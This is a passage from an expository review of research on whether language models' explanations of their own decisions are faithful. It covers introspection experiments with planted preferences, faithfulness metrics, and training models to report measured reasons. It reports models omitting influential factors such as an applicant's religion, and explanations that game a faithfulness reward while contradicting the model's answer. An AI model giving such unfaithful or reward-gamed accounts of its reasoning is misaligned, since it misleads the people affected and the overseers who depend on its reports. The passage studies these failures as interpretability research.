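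The researchers estimated five learned weights from 50 choices, so the estimates contain some error. Random error usually lowers a correlation, so the true correlation between reports and decisions may be somewhat higher than 0.54.

Even so, a correlation of 0.54 over many attributes leaves a lot of doubt about any one of them. The square of the correlation, 0.29, is the share of the variation in learned weights that the reports account for. If the learned weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, their standard deviation is about 58 points, which is the typical error from always guessing zero. Adjusting that guess according to the report would reduce the typical error to 58 × √(1 − 0.54²), or about 49 points.

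The direction of a preference is easier to get right. If the reported and learned weights both followed bell curves centred on zero, the share of cases in which their signs matched would be 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. For r = 0.54, this is about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the reported weight might have the wrong sign in roughly a third of cases, mostly for attributes with little weight. These figures apply to the average of ten answers and are rough, since the planted weights do not follow a bell curve.

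A high correlation can also hide errors of scale. If a model reported every weight at half its true value, the reported and true weights would still have a correlation of 1.

### Training the reports

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models to report their weights, using one accurate report for each of 50 contexts. They tested each model on the other 50 contexts, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of in studies of people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. At a correlation of 0.75, the typical error in the calculation above falls to about 38 points, and about 77% of reported weights have the same sign as the learned ones.

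The training examples used the target weights, but the researchers scored the reports against the learned weights. The two probably differ because of common sense, such as the model's remaining preference for large condos. Training on the learned weights could have raised the score just by teaching the model to report that difference.

A third experiment tested whether the models could report preferences they had not been trained to have. The researchers invented 100 new contexts, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and estimated the weights that the models used in those choices. Training on reports about the original 100 contexts raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights in the new contexts from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

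Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their decisions more generally. The gain is large, but this experiment lacks the main advantage of random weights, which is that a model cannot guess them from common sense. A model may use common sense to choose Jean Valjean's cereal and again to say what matters, without any information about its own decision. The training may also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale better. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses about the same choices would help separate these possibilities.

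### When accurate reports appear

A model that learns a rule can't necessarily report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to follow the planted preferences, with correlations of around 0.9, but only the largest began to report them with any accuracy. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their decisions, and the researchers cannot explain why.

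They then adjusted the training settings for the largest model and measured it at two points.

| Training steps | Learned weights and target weights | Reported weights and learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained this model on reports. Its decisions improved only modestly between the two points, while its reports went from poor to fairly accurate. If the researchers had stopped after 1,000 steps, they would have concluded that the model could hardly describe its preferences. Accurate reports after long training are therefore weak evidence that a model can describe rules it has learned from fewer examples. These correlations are averages over characters, so they are not directly comparable with the GPT-4o figures.

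How accurately a model can report a planted rule seems to depend on where in the network the rule is stored. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, it could not report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use a rule only if the network stores it in an early enough layer.

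They also distinguish a faithful report, which is accurate, from a grounded one, which is accurate because the process it describes helped to cause it. To look for grounding, they estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to its decisions and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. The groups overlapped, so a low score for a single model is not strong evidence that its reports are wrong.

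### Looking inward or remembering a fact

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to make certain choices may also have disposed it to describe them correctly, without any "looking inward". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that the model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences. They also note that an outsider who samples enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

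*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites an experiment in which a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal state, made the model more willing to take risks, and the model reported the change. The paper takes this as a sign that such reports are at least partly introspective. The vector might instead make both risky choices and words about risk more likely, which would produce an accurate report without any introspection.

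If a model reports a weight of −20 and decides as if the weight were −20, the report is faithful, regardless of its source. But a stored description could become outdated if further training changed the model's decisions without updating the description. A bank that retrains its classifier every month could not assume that last month's faithfulness score still applied.

### Using known reasons to test the metrics

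Known reasons can also show whether a faithfulness metric works. If one explanation is more faithful than another, a good metric should give it a higher score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call the probability that it does so the metric's diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

where F is the metric, and u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. A metric that scored explanations at random, without ties, would have a diagnosticity of 0.50.

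The researchers had no planted reasons, so they built pairs in which one explanation was very likely to be more faithful than the other. Each pair contained word-importance scores from a method such as LIME, which they assumed to be more faithful, and random scores. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model, using three text datasets and two models, BERT and a simpler network. If the assumed order is wrong in at most 2% of pairs, for example, the estimated diagnosticity is off by no more than about two percentage points.

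| Metric | BERT | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation of importance with the probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with the probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

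Chan and colleagues recommend the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics. These also need only about five runs of the model per explanation, while the two correlation metrics need 87 on average.

The last metric's diagnosticity is far below chance because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes a label, so both explanations usually score zero, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Suppose a metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 10 of 100 pairs, the unfaithful one higher in 2, and both equally in 88. Its diagnosticity is only 10%, although it is right in 10 of the 12 pairs where the scores differ. Such a metric is seldom informative, but it is also seldom misleading.

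The test is also fairly easy. Random importance scores are a much less realistic error than a coherent, relevant but false explanation such as "salary too low". Some of the supposedly faithful explanations also came from a method that scores each word by how far the probability falls when that word is deleted. Comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing, so its good result is partly due to this overlap.

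### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics by planting different facts in two copies of a language model. In one example, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. The first copy is given the false information that she is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "no". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second, although it is as plausible as "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" and supports the same answer. Zaman and Srivastava use the term "causal diagnosticity" for a metric's ability to tell the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one in such pairs.

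They mostly planted facts by putting them in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves so that the text would mention the planted fact. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. Each row below gives the lowest and highest of eight results, one for each model on each task. The middle four metrics measure how altering a chain of thought affects the answer.

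| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Adding mistakes to the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 |
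| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.32 | 0.94 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It scored slightly above 0.50 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five. The other high-scoring metrics varied widely between models. On fact-checking, replacing the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma. On questions that need several steps, no metric was significantly better than chance.

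Ties account for the scores near zero. Simulatability and word insertion can give an explanation only a few possible values, so the faithful and unfaithful explanations usually score the same. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the dots metric to record only whether the answer changed, instead of the size of the change in probability, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Comparing these metrics with a baseline of 0.50 is therefore misleading, because that baseline assumes there are no ties.

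CC-SHAP's best results, 0.90 and 0.94, are also less impressive than they look, because both come from Gemma on the analogy task, where planting the facts worked worst. To check the planting, the researchers tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models did so for nearly all pairs in fact-checking but for fewer than half in analogies, probably because the planted facts contradicted well-known ones, such as which city is a country's capital. If the planting failed, the researchers don't know which explanation is faithful. Even a successful check shows only that the model assigns the explanation a higher probability, not that the planted fact produced its answer.

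*AttributionLab* provides a further test, on synthetic images, of three metrics that alter the input. It ranked post-hoc methods by their agreement with the hand-wired network's true reasons, then compared this ranking with each metric's ranking. The table shows the rank correlations. In one version of the network, the designers added connections that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how a trained network behaves on unusual images.

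| Metric | Ordinary network | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the most important pixels first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deleting the most important pixels first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N, another test that removes pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is direct evidence for the objection that altered inputs can distort a score because they look strange. It is compatible with the good results for deletion tests on text, because it is easier to tell a reasonable explanation from random numbers than to rank several reasonable ones.

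In the experiment with geometric shapes, Domeniconi and colleagues found that a popular metric called Average Drop agreed least with the reference explanations. Average Drop measures how much a network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted parts of an image. A map that highlights the whole image explains nothing, but it gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged.

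### Whether the results carry over

When a model has acquired its reasons by itself, there are no known true reasons to check its explanations against. This is why *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls its reference explanations "pseudo-ground truth". Tests with planted reasons help evaluate explanations of naturally acquired reasons only to the extent that models report both kinds in a similar way.

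These results may not apply to natural decisions, for several reasons. The planted preferences are simple sums of five attributes, while a natural decision may depend on many factors that interact. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may install a mechanism specific to the task, so it shows what a model can be made to do rather than what it already does. The question in the preference experiments also helps the model by naming the five attributes and asking for a weight for each. A rejected applicant asks an open question, so the classifier has to mention the postcode unprompted. Plunkett and colleagues say that they tested whether models can report such factors, not whether they do so spontaneously.

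A preference for small condos is also harmless, so a model is unlikely to have learned to avoid mentioning it. A model is more likely to have learned to avoid mentioning the influence of an applicant's religion. Arcuschin and colleagues found that when religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision, the model rarely cited it. Planting a socially unacceptable reason would therefore test the bank's problem more closely than planting a random one.

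If a post-hoc method cannot recover a simple planted rule, it probably cannot recover a complicated natural one, because such methods are usually claimed to work on any network of a given type. The inference is weaker for self-explanations. Before Atkinson and colleagues planted any preferences, all but the smallest of their Qwen3 models reported their ordinary preferences better than chance, but several did worse on the planted ones. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the original choices and the original reports. A model can therefore fail on planted reasons and still describe many of its everyday decisions correctly, because its reasons are the ones people would expect. It would be most likely to misdescribe decisions like the postcode rejection, where the real reason is not the obvious one.

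## Training models to report measured reasons

The bank can measure the reasons for its classifier's decisions without loan officers or planted rules. For each past application, it can change the postcode, salary and debt one at a time and record which changes reverse the decision. If only changing the postcode does, the training target for the explanation is "postcode", even if every loan officer would have written "salary too low". Training on these measured reasons aims to teach the classifier to give explanations that are true of itself, whereas training on human reasons, as TED does, teaches it to give the explanations that people would give.

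The training targets are only as accurate as the experiment that produced them. Like other tests that change one feature at a time, the bank's would miss both reasons for a rejection whenever either alone was enough, because changing one would leave the other in place.

### Imitation and self-report

Even with perfect targets, a classifier can score well without using any information about its own decisions. If the target for most rejected applicants from listed postcodes is "postcode", the classifier can learn to write "postcode" for all of them. These explanations would be faithful while the classifier kept deciding by postcode. But another model could learn to write them from the same examples, and they might go on citing postcodes even if the bank later retrained the classifier to ignore them. Such explanations are imitation, whereas a self-report depends on whatever currently produces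 the decision.

A model can give the same explanations on an ordinary test set whether it is imitating its training explanations or reporting on itself. Testing on new examples catches only outright memorisation, as in *WaXup*, where Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that a model trained to describe other fine-tuned models memorised its training set within 300 steps. To tell imitation from self-report, researchers can train a second model on the same explanations and see whether it describes the first model equally well. They can also change the first model's behaviour, leave the target explanations alone, and see whether its explanations follow the behaviour or the targets.

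### Naming the most influential word

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, takes its targets from a deletion test. The researchers replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and measured how far the probability of the model's label fell, which is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. The word with the largest fall became the target, in one of the three styles that Madsen and colleagues tested. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the targets would be:

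- Attribution: the word "hate".
- Redaction: a copy of the tweet with "hate" blanked out.
- Counterfactual: "I love waking up early", in which a new word should produce the model's second most likely label.

They used two sizes of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, natural language inference, and sorting news headlines into four topics. They trained each model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other skills. An explanation passed the test if editing the text as the explanation indicated changed the model's label. The table shows the share that passed before and after training for the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters.

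| Style | Tweets | Natural language inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both models, scores rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct labels instead of the explanations mostly raised scores only slightly or lowered them, so additional training on the tasks does not explain the improvement.

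A score of 0.255 is close to the highest that any one-word attribution could have achieved, because deleting one word often leaves the label unchanged. On a sample of the training tweets, deleting the word measured as most influential reversed this model's label only 30% of the time. With two labels, that word should reverse the label whenever any single word would, so the maximum is close to 30%.

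The attribution style carried over best to tasks the model had not trained on. After training on tweets, the larger model's score rose by 0.072 on natural language inference and 0.044 on news topics, roughly half the gain from training on those tasks directly. The other two styles did not carry over reliably. Training also transferred somewhat between styles. A model that had learned to name influential words in tweets got better at blanking them out and replacing them.

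The researchers ask whether the models had merely learned a trick for passing the test. The words in explanations that passed varied with the task. For tweets, the model trained on attributions often named "not", "hate" and "love", and for news it named "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". This rules out a fixed list of words, but it is weak evidence against imitation, because someone who had never used the model could guess that "Iraq" suggests world news and "hate" a negative tweet. The study has no second model trained on the same targets, so its results cannot distinguish knowledge of this classifier from knowledge of which words usually matter to any classifier.

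### Rewarding a mention only when the word mattered

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's high-scoring explanations more likely. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and compared the model's answers with and without it. The model then wrote 16 explanations of its answer to the altered question. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

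The researchers tried two kinds of insertion: a random adverb or adjective, and a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They trained the models on two datasets, then tested them on new questions from those datasets and on two datasets not used in training. The scores are Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

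| Insertion | Model | Same datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Cheah and colleagues conclude that the training generalises well to unseen datasets. That holds for hints, but for random words, Llama's scores are within the margin of error of zero and Qwen's hardly changed. They also highlight a score of 0.178 for a Llama model tested on the kind of insertion it had not trained on. In their text, this model was trained on random words and tested on hints. In their results table, 0.178 is instead the score for training on hints and testing on random words, and the score for the direction given in the text is 0.057.

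Only the hint training carried over, which may be because a simple rule can usually tell when a hint changed the answer. The hint always suggests a wrong answer, and the model sees its own answer before it explains it. If the answer matches the hint, the hint probably changed it. A model could therefore earn much of the reward by mentioning the hint whenever its answer agrees with it, and an outside observer could apply the same rule just as well. No such rule works for a random adverb. The experiments do not test this explanation.

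Cheah and colleagues checked for several ways of gaming the reward. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions had changed the answer, so always mentioning the insertion, or never mentioning it, earns only half the available reward. They found no sign that models copied more of the question into their explanations to be sure of a match. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention the insertion when it shouldn't, but it also gives the reader less information.

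A model can earn a reward for mentioning an inserted word without explaining the word's effect. One question described Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one answer option made a model switch to another option, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, a model explained that Remy would go on giving directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, although it contradicts the chosen answer and does not say that the inserted word made the model reject the option containing it. An accurate explanation that paraphrased the word would have earned nothing, as in earlier insertion tests.

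In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen3's predictions for random words reached a correlation of 0.55 with the truth. But this training evidently did not carry over to the models' explanations, in which they still failed to mention the influential words and often wrote that these words had no effect.

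The measured reasons could also go out of date. Cheah and colleagues measured each insertion's influence on the model's decisions before training and did not update the measurements. They say in one place that the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions and in another that it used the original model's. If it used the original model's, a high score could mean that the explanations accurately describe the original model rather than the trained one.

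### Whether a model explains itself better than others can

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that is unavailable to an outsider with the same training data. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection in this way, as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, tested for such access by training different models to explain the same one. They asked three kinds of question:

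- What does a pattern in the model's internal state represent? If the pattern is strong when the model reads "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer is "city names".
- What happens if part of the internal state is replaced? While the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers swap in a state from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the output changes, and to what.
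- What happens if a hint is removed from a multiple-choice question? The explainer has to say whether the answer changes, and to what.

The researchers obtained the targets by running these experiments, except those for the patterns, which came from an automated system that describes the texts in which each pattern is strong. The table gives the share of fully correct answers to the last two questions.

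| Question | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | By itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an internal state | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Replacing an internal state | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Because both models had this advantage, it can't be due to one being a better explainer overall. The untrained models almost never got the whole answer right, so the ability came from training.

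Li and colleagues froze the model they wanted to explain and trained a copy of it as the explainer, so the explainer describes the model it used to be rather than its current self. The copy starts with the same knowledge and the same mistakes. When asked what the original would answer without the hint, it may work out its own answer and report that, which will often match the original's. Qwen3 has no such advantage when predicting what Llama would choose. In the experiments on internal states, leaving the inserted state out of the explainer's input lowered Qwen3's score only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above Llama's score with the state included. Most of Qwen3's advantage over Llama therefore did not come from reading the inserted state.

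The descriptions of internal patterns show even more clearly that an explainer's performance depends on its resemblance to the model it explains. On a 100-point scale, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 for describing its own patterns, but its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and its instruction-tuned version 77.1. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best. Gemma 2 9B scored 43.5% when explaining itself, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1% when explaining it. Li and colleagues report that explainers generally did better the more their internal states resembled those of the model they explained. They still call a model's advantage in explaining itself privileged access, although closely related models share that advantage over unrelated ones.

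These scores also depend on measured reference descriptions, which can be wrong just as human ones can. When the researchers inspected 100 descriptions that had received the lowest mark, they attributed only about 27% to real errors by the explainer. They attributed over 40%, the largest group, to poor reference descriptions.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access when predicting their own behaviour, though performance does not carry over simply from one task or model to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which models predicted sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, no better for themselves than for other models. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change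 their behaviour, do not claim that the models do this through privileged access.

### When behaviour changes but the targets do not

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured how Qwen3 8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained the model to report those changes. The training targets stayed fixed, but training on explanations also changed the model's answers, so after a while the targets no longer fully described its behaviour. The researchers used this mismatch to distinguish imitation of the targets from self-report.

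Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training target is "the answer would change to B". After some training, the model answers B in both cases. It will still report a change if it imitates the target, but it will say the answer would stay the same if it reports on its current behaviour.

To limit the drift, the researchers minimised

explanation error + λ × change in the model's answers

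where the explanation error is the mismatch with the fixed targets, and the second term penalises answers that move away from the original model's. With λ = 1, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour in about 88% of cases and the targets in 78.5%. Where the two disagreed, the explanations sided with current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging who was at fault in a personal story, and 63% in one about whether the model would refuse a request if the user's stated role were removed.

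One could object that the model's behaviour had drifted towards something easier to describe. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the original Qwen3 on the drifted model's answers and explanations. The copy described the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points below the drifted model's accuracy in describing itself.

The model could also explain behaviour it had not been trained to explain. Guo and colleagues added made-up science questions, on topics such as "pseudoalloy microphases", and trained the model to answer them but not to explain its answers. It then predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions with 90.5% accuracy. A second model, which had the same explanation training but was not trained on the made-up questions, predicted the first model's behaviour on them only at chance level.

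Without the penalty (λ = 0), the model's answers drifted much further and the result reversed, with its explanations matching the old targets better than its current behaviour. The same targets can therefore produce something closer to imitation or to self-report, depending on the rest of the training.

### How closely the targets had to match

Guo and colleagues suspected that the explanations follow the model's current behaviour only if most of the targets stay accurate during training. To test this, they measured the model's behaviour again at every training step, made a chosen share of the targets match it, and made the rest deliberately wrong. When at least 70% of the targets were right, the explanations followed the model's current behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither the current model nor the original one. Similarity between the current and original models was about the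 same throughout, at roughly 50%, so the difference here came from how well the targets fitted the current model.

One interpretation is that when most targets are true, a model can fit them most easily by reusing the computation that produces its answers, but this advantage disappears when many targets are wrong. Measurements of internal states support the idea of reuse. The researchers transferred states between questions and recorded the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 before training.

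The 70% figure comes from one model on one task, so it is not a general threshold. It was also measured at a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) five times the usual one, because at the usual rate even many wrong targets did little damage. Other results in the paper do not fit a 70% threshold. When the researchers replaced all of Qwen3's targets with ones measured on Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen3's in only 53% of cases, the explanations' accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched Qwen3's own behaviour more closely than they matched either set of targets. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from its targets, but widened the margin by which its explanations matched its current behaviour better than the targets. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the model drifted less, but its explanations no longer matched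 its current behaviour better than the targets. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement cannot be the only factor.

These experiments rule out pure imitation of the targets, at least for these models and tasks. When the targets and the model's new behaviour disagreed about hints, the model's reports matched the new behaviour four times out of five, which would not happen if it had only memorised the targets or learned the pattern behind them. The experiments do not show that the model examines how it reached an answer. It could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that with its actual answer, so its reports would automatically track any change in behaviour. This may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered, since the reports are accurate and stay accurate when the model changes. It would not show how the model weighed the evidence.

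As in the experiments with planted preferences, the question also tells the model which factor to consider. A bank that asks "Would the decision change if the postcode were different?" already suspects the postcode. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, so it did not have to find the relevant factor among many. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results with planted hints may be too optimistic, citing a training method that improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Their own training on varied, naturally occurring behaviour generalised better, including to hints that the models had not trained on, but only for yes-or-no predictions about a specified edit. The results were mixed when they trained models to state the causes of their behaviour in their own words, which is what a rejected applicant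 would ask for.
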